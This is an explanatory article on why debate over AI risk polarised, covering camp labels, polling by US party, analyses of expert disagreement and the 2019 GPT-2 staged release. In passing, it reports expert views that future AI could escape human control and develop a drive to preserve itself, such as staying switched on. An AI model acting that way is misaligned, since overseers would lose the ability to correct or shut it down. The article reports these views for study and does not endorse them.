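# Why public debate about AI risk became polarised, and how qualified positions are received

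## The camps in the AI debate and what polarisation means

The public debate about artificial intelligence (AI) is over how dangerous advanced systems could become, how much good they could do, and what governments should do about them now. It became much more prominent after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. News reports usually present it as a fight between two camps. "Doomers" think advanced AI may well cause human extinction or a catastrophe on that scale. "Boosters" promote the technology and play down its risks. Both labels are mostly hostile and used mainly by opponents. People whose views fall in between often complain that both camps attack them for holding a middle position.

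That complaint could be true, but it's harder to establish than it looks. It rests on the assumptions that there are two camps, that a person can hold a position between them, and that the debate has polarised in some definite sense.

### Who gets which label

*Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide to the dispute written by the news agency AFP in September 2026 and published by eNCA, describes "warring camps" and a "cautious middle". Its doomers include Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who led the warnings in the months after ChatGPT. They also include Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies. The label is therefore broad, since Anthropic builds increasingly capable versions of the technology that Yudkowsky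 expects to kill everyone.

The guide places the accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI as fast as they can, opposite them. Its main examples are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. It also includes Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. LeCun is an odd fit because the guide places him there for having spent years calling the warnings of existential danger overblown, and a person can hold that forecast alongside almost any view of regulation. Unlike the other labels, "accelerationist" is one that some people chose for themselves, as members of the online movement "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, did.

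The "cautious middle" is a list of companies. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon appear there as large corporations that don't want to end up on the wrong side of a political fight. This commercial stance is different from a qualified position, which is a view that accepts part of what each camp says, or that comes with conditions or explicit uncertainty. A firm can take the stance without holding any such view, and people who do hold one can argue for it quite fiercely.

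### Why two camps are too few

The day before eNCA published the guide, Lennard (2026) objected to "the binary between AI apocalypse and AI redemption" in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. Lennard complained that accepting this binary means ignoring data centres and AI weapons while technology executives get rich. This position doesn't fit under any of the guide's headings.

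A few years earlier, people with Lennard's concerns made up one of the two camps. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) argued against a false binary between "Ethics" (researchers who work on present harms such as bias and inequality) and "Alignment" (researchers who worry about losing control of powerful systems). The open letters of 2023 had brought that split to wide attention. The paper mentioned accelerationists only in a longer list of other groups, alongside security professionals, regulators and the open-source community. People still describe the debate as having two camps, even though one of the original two is no longer counted, and that alone is a reason to suspect that the number two comes from the way people tell the story.

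Bristow and colleagues also object that the debate contains many separate questions, such as whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether AI companies hold an undemocratic amount of power, and whether openly released models will become a serious risk. Answers to these may correlate with a camp, but many people combine them in ways that match neither stereotype, and people on the political left and right are on both sides of the question of uncontrollable AI.

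Two later attempts at counting do better than the press. Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI*, distinguish four narratives. The article followed a surge of news coverage in 2023, in which, according to Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024), 46% of articles on generative AI were negative. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, distinguish three groups and read one founding text from each:

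- *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established organisation concerned with extinction risk
- Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023)
- the *Research Philosophy* (2022) of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works on harms to marginalised communities

None of those texts belongs to the fourth narrative of Gilardi and colleagues, "balanced risks". A fair example of it is a 2023 essay in *Time* by Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, whose full title adds that people should talk about present harms too. Side by side, the schemes look like this:

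| Core belief | Gilardi and colleagues | Oldenburg and Papyshev | AFP guide on eNCA | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future systems could escape human control, with results up to extinction | Existential risk | Existential risk proponents | Doomers | MIRI, *The Problem* |
| The benefits of rapid development far outweigh the risks, and existential risk is zero or close to it | Effective accelerationist | Accelerationists | Accelerationists | Andreessen, *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* |
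| Harms such as deepfake pornography, unequal access and environmental damage matter more than speculative ones | Real, immediate societal risks | Critical AI scholars | No place | DAIR, *Research Philosophy* |
| Both kinds of risk are real, and policy should address them together | Balanced risks | No place | No place | Brauner and Chan, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* |

Even four rows leave some people out. The accelerationist narrative combines a policy (build quickly) with a forecast (catastrophe is almost impossible), so someone who accepts a real chance of catastrophe but still wants to build quickly fits none of the rows. The balanced narrative compares one kind of risk with another, rather than risk with benefit. The number of camps also depends on who is counting. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) includes national security, which none of the rows covers,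 among the factions' motives.

Oldenburg and Papyshev have no fourth group partly because they chose to study manifestos, in which movements leave out their qualifications. They call the result a snapshot and don't claim to cover every position. One of their findings bears directly on the moderates' complaint. Each of the three texts presents the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt its remedy: a global "off switch" for MIRI, free markets for Andreessen, and for DAIR a redistribution of power over research, including the right not to build. Someone who believes this would see a half-measure as a slow way of losing, and would probably have little patience for compromise.

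But having three camps also makes being attacked by both sides poor evidence of moderation, because each camp has two sets of opponents. In his manifesto, Andreessen dismisses worries about both extinction and ethics, and DAIR, as Oldenburg and Papyshev read it, regards both MIRI's fears and Andreessen's optimism as distractions from real harm. MIRI's position is about as unqualified as positions get, yet both Andreessen and DAIR reject it.

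### What polarisation means

The word "polarisation" covers several things that don't always occur together. *The evolving study of political polarization* (Erdogan, Jaworsky and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a dozen varieties, but four terms are enough to describe the AI debate.

**Polarisation**, in the strict sense, means that opinions move towards two opposed extremes, leaving fewer people in between. A graph of those opinions would show two humps with a dip in the middle. Political scientists rarely find this pattern among ordinary citizens. *Do Polarization Narratives Apply to Politics on the Periphery?*, a study of Atlantic Canada, calls it highly unlikely in practice and finds much stronger evidence of polarisation among political elites. *What polarizes citizens?*, which uses a German online panel, reports that European studies have also consistently failed to find it. AI could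 be an exception, which surveys can check, but the starting assumption should be that the public hasn't split in two.

**Sorting** is the bundling of separate opinions, so that a person's view on one question predicts their views on the others. Suppose 100 people divide evenly over whether AI could cause a catastrophe and over whether governments should license the largest models. If their answers to the two questions are unrelated, about 25 people will hold each of the four combinations of views. If opinion is completely sorted, 50 people fear a catastrophe and want licences, 50 do neither, and nobody holds a mixed combination. This shift can happen without anyone becoming more extreme, and each question still divides the group 50–50.

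For qualified positions, the distance between camps matters less than sorting, in which every issue divides along the same line. *'Them' without 'us'*, a study of Brazil, argues that sorted political parties can disagree on nearly everything even when they stand quite close together. Bristow and colleagues worry that the same could happen in the AI debate. Sorting makes people easier to stereotype and leaves fewer of what they call "surprising validators", people who side with the other camp on some point and so help each group understand the other.

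**Affective polarisation** is dislike and distrust of the other camp's members, however far apart the camps' opinions are. Mason (2015), in *I Disrespectfully Agree*, argues that this hostility has risen in the United States more than positions on the issues have diverged. In a summary for LSE (2015), Mason describes a comparison of Americans who held almost identical positions but differed in how closely their party and ideological identities aligned. Those with well-aligned identities were much more biased and angrier at the opposing presidential candidate, which shows that people can agree on the issues and still be furious with each other. The effect may be weaker in the AI debate, because its camps are young, while American party loyalties are old and strong.

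**False polarisation** is the belief that two sides are further apart than they are. It may partly come from what Erdogan and colleagues call expressive responding, where people exaggerate a disagreement to show loyalty to their own group. Bristow and colleagues think the traditional press and social media overstate the conflict between Ethics and Alignment, but they don't measure this.

An example shows how the four differ. Two engineers, Marta and Joel, despise each other's side of the debate, but both put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe at 10%. Marta thinks that is ample reason to license the largest models. Joel thinks licences would hand the industry to its biggest firms without reducing the risk.

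Marta and Joel agree on the size of the risk. They disagree on regulation, but a disagreement between two people doesn't show whether the wider public has polarised. If most opponents of licensing put the risk near zero, the debate is sorted and Joel is an exception, so anyone who guessed Joel's forecast from Joel's politics would be wrong. The contempt is affective polarisation. If Joel assumes that Marta thinks doom is nearly certain, and Marta assumes that Joel thinks it impossible, that is false polarisation. A newspaper could easily cast one as a doomer and the other as a booster.

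### What a case has to show

The claim to test is that qualified positions draw hostility from both camps *because* they are qualified. Many people with qualified positions are attacked, but that doesn't establish the cause, since many people with unqualified positions are attacked too.

Critics of a qualified claim may be responding to a shortened version of it, so it helps to establish first what the person said, including any conditions. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combined an analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews with AI professionals. Interviewees who took up moral questions tended to stress either the benefits or the risks, seldom both. The paper also suggests that complicated messages lose their details as they spread. For example, a warning that superintelligence is coming and that governments must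 therefore regulate strictly may reach investors only as the news that superintelligence is coming, which excites them. On this account, people with no hostility to moderation can attack moderates because the moderate part of the message never reached them. Anthis and colleagues offer this as a plausible mechanism and did not measure its effect.

A claim that someone was attacked by "both sides" also depends on who the critics were and what they objected to. They may have been prominent figures in each camp or a few anonymous accounts, and they may not have been hostile at all. A reviewer who argues that a forecast is wrong is disagreeing with its author, which is a normal part of reviewing.

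Qualified positions could draw the same attacks even if nobody disliked qualification. One possible reason is that both camps disagree with the content. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed the arguments that leading optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast, and concluded that the two groups differ mainly over causes and forecasts, and much less over morals. If so, both camps will criticise a forecast in the middle because they think it is wrong.

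People who warn about AI risk also have their motives questioned. In *The death of humanity*, a *Fortune* commentary, Messer (2026) dismisses warnings of doom with the line "Everyone selling you that story is selling you something." That charge applies equally to someone who thinks extinction is certain and someone who puts it at 10%. The AFP guide on eNCA reports that accelerationists call doomers a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals, and that critics call Amodei a hypocrite for warning about a technology that Anthropic sells. Amodei's views may well be qualified, but that accusation is about Anthropic's business.

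Money is the third factor, and each side makes accusations about the other. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes Twitter accounts that accuse people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign. Johnston, who sides with the accused, replies that industry insiders and political groups are amplifying those accounts, but grants that well-funded groups promote the warnings too. Where someone does pay for an attack, the target's policy probably matters more than the target's tone. A moderate bill that might pass threatens an industry more than a radical one that won't, so moderates could attract more hostility than radicals do.

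The strongest support for the claim would be a critic who objects to the qualification itself, for instance by calling it cowardice or cover for the other side. It would also support the claim if the same critics went easier on someone who stated a similar view without the conditions, or grew more hostile after a position had moved towards their own. The claim is weaker if critics make the same charges against unqualified opponents, or if one of the camps welcomes the qualified position. Outside an experiment, the same person rarely presents a view to the same audience both with and without qualifications, so most real cases can count against the claim more easily than they can prove it.

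## How divided the public and the experts are when asked

American polls find a large group worried about AI, a smaller ambivalent group and very few enthusiasts. They do not show a public split into two large groups, doomers and boosters, with few people in between. Experts look more divided, but how much more depends on which experts are surveyed, and the study that found the sharpest split drew its experts from a podcast.

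### What Americans tell pollsters

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, has asked people how they feel about AI's growing role in everyday life. They can answer that they are more concerned, more excited, or both in equal measure. Its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the full series of results.

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
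|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, in the months after the release of ChatGPT. The totals have hardly changed since, given the latest survey's margin of error of 1.8 percentage points (Pew Research Center, 2026). Since 2021, only the share of people who are more concerned than excited has grown, while the share who are mostly excited has halved. Concern is still rising among adults under 30, as it did earlier among everyone else. In 2024, 39% of them were more concerned than excited, and 55% are now.

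Someone who has never thought about AI could answer "equally both", so that answer doesn't amount to a qualified position. A finer scale helps, such as the one reported in *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 US citizens what effect AI would have on the country over the next ten years. 7% expected a very positive effect, 11% somewhat positive, 32% equally positive and negative, 20% somewhat negative and 22% very negative. The middle answer was the most common, but more than twice as many people expected a negative effect (42%) as a positive one (18%).

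The same survey has better evidence that people hold mixed views. While 57% expected AI to be good for medical research, only 17% expected it to be good for the United States overall. So at least 40% expected AI to benefit medical research but did not expect it to be good for the country overall.

On regulation, 65% said the government had done too little, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. Optimism does predict less appetite for rules, but the link is loose. Among people who expected a very negative effect, 83% said "too little", and so did 43% of those who expected a very positive one. Another 53% of these optimists were content with current policy, which leaves about 4% for "too much". The classic booster combination, great hopes for AI and a wish for fewer rules, therefore barely exists in this sample. (The subgroup is tiny, and an accelerationist might be perfectly happy with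 the present government's policy.)

Fear of extinction is also common, at least in a mild form. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll from September, found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if this slowed development. But when asked to choose, 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

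Fear of extinction from AI doesn't seem to have much effect on how people rank political issues. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

Concern about AI is lower in many of the 24 other countries that Pew surveyed than in the United States, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026), so the level of worry may be partly specific to Americans. The comparison does not show whether people in those countries are more or less divided.

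### Where the parties differ

In June 2025 Pew found almost no difference between the American parties in concern about AI. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, reported that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. Another 39% in each party were equally concerned and excited, according to Mahoning Matters, a local news site that covered the poll.

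The parties' matching levels of concern in Pew's 2025 survey may be temporary, because the two were moving in opposite directions. Concern among Democrats had risen from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, while concern among Republicans had fallen nine points since 2023.

Polls from 2026 fit that reading, but their questions differ, so they can't confirm it. Democrats are now usually more worried than Republicans, by a margin that depends on the wording. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) researchers found almost no party gap in whether people consider AI at least somewhat risky for society, whereas YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a wide gap in whether people consider the risks "very serious". Questions about the pace of AI development and its regulation also show gaps of various sizes, as in Labow's *Most adults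 think AI is developing too fast* (2026), which covers a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Question and date | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited, June 2025 | Anderson and Bishop | 51% | 50% | 1 |
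| AI at least somewhat risky for society, 2026 | University of Wisconsin–Madison | 85% | 84% | 1 |
| Want more regulation, October 2026 | Navigator Research | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| AI developing too fast, September 2026 | Labow | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Government has done too little, February–March 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Risks "very serious", September 2026 | YouGov | 53% | 29% | 24 |

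On all but the last of these questions, at least half of each party gives the same answer. The parties differ mainly in how strongly they feel, and a question that combines "somewhat" and "very" hides this. The exact gaps are also somewhat uncertain. On the pace of AI, YouGov found a 12-point gap between the parties in July, while the September poll found a 22-point gap.

Fox News (2026) did find opposing party majorities on whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation. Six in ten Democrats wanted it to coordinate, and six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. This looks like an older disagreement about foreign policy applied to AI.

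Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* describes a survey in which 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict regulation. The pollster concluded that party doesn't matter, because it had no significant effect after the researchers controlled for other characteristics, including ideology. But liberals are mostly Democrats and conservatives mostly Republicans, so controlling for ideology removes much of the party difference that the test was meant to find.

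Division is clearest on questions of trust. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares Pew's February 2026 survey with one from 2024. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70% to 61%, while among Democrats it rose from 54% to 74%. In 2024, the parties had almost equal confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, but by 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked that confidence.

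Company reputations have moved the same way. According to The Washington Times (2026), OpenAI's score in the Axios Harris poll was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also shifted towards Republicans for Nvidia, Meta and X. The newspaper's remark that Democrats have "almost no favorable view" of such companies is overstated, since it also reports that 35% of Democrats had become more positive about AI in the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans.

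### Whether party leaders caused the gaps

Political scientists' standard explanation for gaps like these is that most people have no detailed opinion on a new technology, so they use a trusted leader's position as a shortcut. Supporters of the other party may respond by leaning the opposite way. A gap can then open without anyone learning anything new about AI. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes a study that predicts this will happen, with AI absorbed into existing disputes over issues such as labour and corporate regulation.

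Politicians have given voters more partisan cues about AI. In *How new issues become polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) describe 2017 to 2022 as a period of bipartisan opportunity, in which state legislatures introduced nearly 150 AI bills, and see fewer openings for cooperation since. Experiments on other subjects show that such cues shift opinion, within limits. Robison ran three for *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* and found that a party's endorsement sways its supporters much less once they learn that lobbyists or donors were behind it. Industry spending on elections might therefore make the endorsements it pays for less persuasive.

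The polls don't show that party leaders caused the gaps. A simpler explanation for the change in confidence in government is that "the U.S. government" meant Joe Biden's administration in 2024 and Donald Trump's in 2026, and people tend to trust their own side in office. Answers to a Pew survey in March 2025 also probably had more to do with views of the U.S. government and the European Union than with views of AI. Anderson and Bishop report that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so.

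Confidence in companies makes a better test, because an election didn't change who controls them. Anthropic is an exception to the trend. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products after it refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and its reputation differs by just one point between the parties. Such a small gap would be expected if Republicans took their cue from Trump. But 2026 was Anthropic's first year in the poll, so its gap before the order is unknown. Democrats could also have turned against the other companies because of what those companies did.

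Many Republicans haven't followed Trump on the AI policy he has promoted most openly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump opposes slowing AI down, but that 54% of Republicans polled think it is moving too fast. Politico's *Poll* (2026) found Trump voters more optimistic about AI than Kamala Harris voters, but still sceptical of letting the industry develop without government safeguards. Dean Ball, lead author of the administration's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the case for no regulation. Gallup (2026) found that Republicans were still the most trusting group, but their trust had dropped from 41% to 35% in a year.

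The timing also fits the theory poorly, because Democrats' concern rose fastest between 2021 and 2023, when a Democrat was president. Cues may have widened the gap in trust since then, but showing this would require an experiment that attributes a position on AI to a party leader for only some respondents, or a study that follows the same people before and after a leader speaks.

For now, AI is less partisan than most issues, but the parties are still far apart on it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Harris would have handled each of eight policy areas better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes, a gap of 65 points, which was the smallest of the eight.

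### How podcast guests argue about AI risk

*Why They Disagree*, an analysis of Lex Fridman's podcast by Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, shows experts much more sharply divided. Fridman interviews researchers, executives and other public figures, usually for two or three hours. The study covers nearly all of the first 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026.

Two language models separately summarised what each guest had said about AI's effects, and a third compared the summaries with the transcript and produced a final version. The same three-model process then broke each summary into "reasoning chains", each made up of a conclusion, the premises that support it and the logical links between them. Where an argument needed a premise that the guest never stated, the models added it and marked it as implicit. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, typically resting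 on about five premises each. Three quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one implicit premise.

The models sorted the premises into five types:

| Type | What it asserts | Example from the podcast |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Something is or has been the case | Countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs (Yann LeCun) |
| Forecast | Something will happen | AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves (Roman Yampolskiy) |
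| Causal | One thing leads to another | A personal AI assistant would block manipulative AI as a spam filter blocks junk mail (LeCun) |
| Definitional | What a term or category covers | Controlling a superintelligence for ever is like building a perpetual safety machine (Yampolskiy) |
| Evaluative | Something is good or bad | Real human interaction is preferable to interaction with AI (Andrew Huberman) |

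The models also labelled each conclusion as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. Of the 209 conclusions on existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Pairing every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one gives 9,222 pairs, or 9,182 without those in which both came from the same speaker. The models judged that one person could not consistently hold both conclusions in 82.0% of these pairs, compared with 36.9% of the pairs on jobs and 25.7% on human relationships. An optimist and a pessimist about existential risk therefore usually can't both be right, whereas those who disagree about AI companions often can, because they are making claims about different things.

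For the pairs that conflicted, the models looked for the premises responsible and separated "root" disagreements from those that would disappear once the speakers had settled a root. The study then compared each type of premise's share of the root disagreements with its share of all premises in the existential-risk chains. Causal premises made up 40.1% of root disagreements but 28.6% of all premises, and forecasts made up 25.7% against 10.7%. Facts and values produced less than their share of root disagreements, with facts at 19.0% against 38.6% and values at 11.1% against 16.6%.

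The debate about jobs followed a similar pattern, with forecasts alone making up nearly half of the roots. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in the debate about relationships, but that part of the study had too few conclusions for the difference to be statistically significant.

LeCun concluded that catastrophic risks are overstated and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. Part of the argument is that an AI trying to manipulate people will have to get past their own AI assistants, which will be at least as smart, and that breakthroughs spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting, decisive advantage. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, appeared in a separate episode and so didn't reply to these points directly. Yampolskiy argued that permanent control would require the most complex software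 ever written to run without a single bug for a hundred years or more. The models added the implicit premise that nobody has ever managed anything like it. Yampolskiy also said that there is no second chance with an existential risk.

The models traced this dispute to three roots:

- a forecast: whether AI will become more capable gradually enough for safety measures to keep up
- a causal claim: whether a large population of well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable
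- a factual claim: whether the history of countermeasures tells us anything about failures that nobody recovers from

Four further disagreements depend on the forecast. Yampolskiy and LeCun both regard extinction as unacceptable, so an appeal to the value of human life wouldn't change either man's mind. Someone could also hold a position between theirs, agreeing with Yampolskiy that permanent safety is impossible to guarantee and with LeCun about how likely disaster is. People take a similar view of flying, which they consider a manageable risk even though nobody can guarantee that no airliner will ever crash again. Whether that view is sensible for AI depends on the causal question, because air travel continues after a crash.

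The 16 neutral conclusions probably don't show that middle positions are rare among experts. Fridman chooses the guests, and someone with a striking thesis makes for a better three-hour interview than someone who thinks the evidence is unclear. The study also counts conclusions rather than people, so a guest who returns to the subject several times has more influence on the totals. The labels are crude too. A guest who thinks catastrophe is unlikely but wants strict precautions has a qualified position, but the study might well record it as one optimistic conclusion and one pessimistic one.

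Existential risk does seem to divide these guests more than other topics do, so the podcast can't be the whole explanation. With the same host and method, about a third of the conclusions on relationships were neutral, compared with fewer than 8% on existential risk.

The finding about values has a different weakness, which is that the models had to infer the 42.5% of evaluative premises that guests left unstated. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the extracted chains and accepted 196 without reservation. That is reassuring, but the chains came from the same 30 summaries the students had used in an earlier, less successful round, and the students checked only the extraction of the chains, not the later judgements about which premises conflict.

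### What a survey of experts found

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom don't appear on podcasts. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, which Yampolskiy has put at 99% and LeCun at close to zero.) Most of those emailed had published papers at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who took part, about two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety.

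Field found two clusters of belief. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They think that catastrophic risks are overstated, that future systems won't have goals of their own, and that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves. People in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Those in the first cluster also tended to want artificial general intelligence sooner. Anthis and colleagues, who interviewed AI professionals, identified the nature of AI (tool or mind) and the pace of its development as two separate debates, but in Field's sample opinions on the two tended to go together.

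The sorting is fairly loose, however. Field linked two beliefs when their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Before any reading, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. They hold the qualified position that people exaggerate the danger but researchers should still worry about it.

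Much of the difference between groups comes from the safety researchers. Asked whether the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Academics averaged 3.27 and industry professionals 3.57, both fairly close to the neutral 3. An average near the midpoint can conceal two opposed groups, but it doesn't suggest that most of the profession are AI enthusiasts. There were only about ten safety researchers, and most came through the fellowship programme that funded Field's work.

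The survey's response rate of roughly 10% is another reason for caution, because people interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. Field also cites a much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which about 40% of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance.

Field suspects that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Only 21% of respondents knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would pursue certain others, such as staying switched on, because they help it achieve the original goal. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) People who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak, at −0.23, and the causation could easily run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason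 to read about the idea.

### How little experts moved

Field also tested whether reading would change anyone's mind. Participants each read one of four randomly assigned texts, then rated the same statements again. The texts were an essay by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, an older warning by the technologist Bill Joy, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a *Wired* article that didn't mention extinction and served as a baseline. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to show that the readings had any effect. This result doesn't support the theory that sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments, but participants spent only a few minutes reading an excerpt, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

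In *Why They Disagree*, a study published in 2025, Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tried a much more intensive approach. They ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out exactly where they disagree. Small groups of experts with opposing views on AI risk spent months in structured discussion. The study found that the experts converged very little, and that their disagreement also rested on causal models and forecasts rather than on morals.

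A lack of evidence could explain that result, even if the participants weren't stubborn. If the main question is how fast AI will improve and whether its failures will be recoverable, much of the evidence that would settle it doesn't exist yet, and months of discussion can't supply it. Koçak and colleagues worry that, in the meantime, a disagreement about forecasts could harden into one about identity and values, which new evidence is much less likely to resolve.

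## GPT-2's delayed release in 2019: when a warning is read as advertising

When evidence can't settle a forecast, people look at who is making it and what they stand to gain. In February 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared misuse. Many researchers took the warning as advertising.

### What OpenAI held back, and for how long

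GPT-2 continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit. It did worse on technical subjects, and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

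OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped only to gain time for a discussion. In its announcement, which included a note that it was hiring, OpenAI never called GPT-2 too dangerous to release.

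In May OpenAI announced that it would release the model in stages. Irene Solaiman and 14 co-authors (2019) write in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the purpose was to leave time between releases to analyse risks and benefits. The model sizes below are the slightly corrected figures OpenAI gave in August.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version (parameters) | OpenAI's position at the time |
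|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | The full model could produce deceptive or abusive text at scale |
| May | 355 million | Misuse risk is well below the full model's, and many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups have replicated GPT-2, and readers find its text convincing |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

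Synced (2019) reported the final release on 5 November. By then OpenAI had findings from its research partners. Readers surveyed by Cornell University gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the lab thought the detector wasn't reliable enough to use alone.

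The lack of known misuse doesn't show whether the delay was sensible. There may never have been much to fear, but few outsiders had the full model for most of those nine months, and OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat.

### Who objected, and to what

Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, called OpenAI's decision "Malicious BS" in a tweet, according to a Verge report reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2019). She argued that withholding such models put academics at a disadvantage, because they can't afford to build their own. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) described "massive blowback", with researchers accusing OpenAI of a media stunt that stirred up fear and hype.

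The way OpenAI told the press made this worse. It had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, The Next Web reported, so the stories all appeared on the same day. Axios's reporters got to try the model, but most of the researchers who could have judged it did not. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford thesis, draws on interviews with 42 members of the AI research community and offers a good explanation of why they read a warning as a boast. A new and powerful capability earns a lab scientific credit but also makes its model risky, so the lab can't announce the risk without seeming to claim the credit. University researchers already thought that industry labs took too much credit.

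Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning academic, made the case at length in a blog post that Zeus News reproduced. The staff's worries seemed plausible to him, but he argued that OpenAI had a history of using safety to win press coverage for immature work, and that dozens of labs could have made the same advance as GPT-2 within a month or two. A reader replied by quoting the passage in which OpenAI had conceded that others could copy the model. Lipton answered that a publicity stunt was the wrong way to start a serious discussion.

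Other critics wanted the model released. Hugh Zhang, in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. People who know that photographs can be faked are harder to fool, whereas knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it. On this view, the best defence against machine-written text is to let everyone see how good it is. Zhang accepted that a short delay might be wise, provided that OpenAI committed to a release date.

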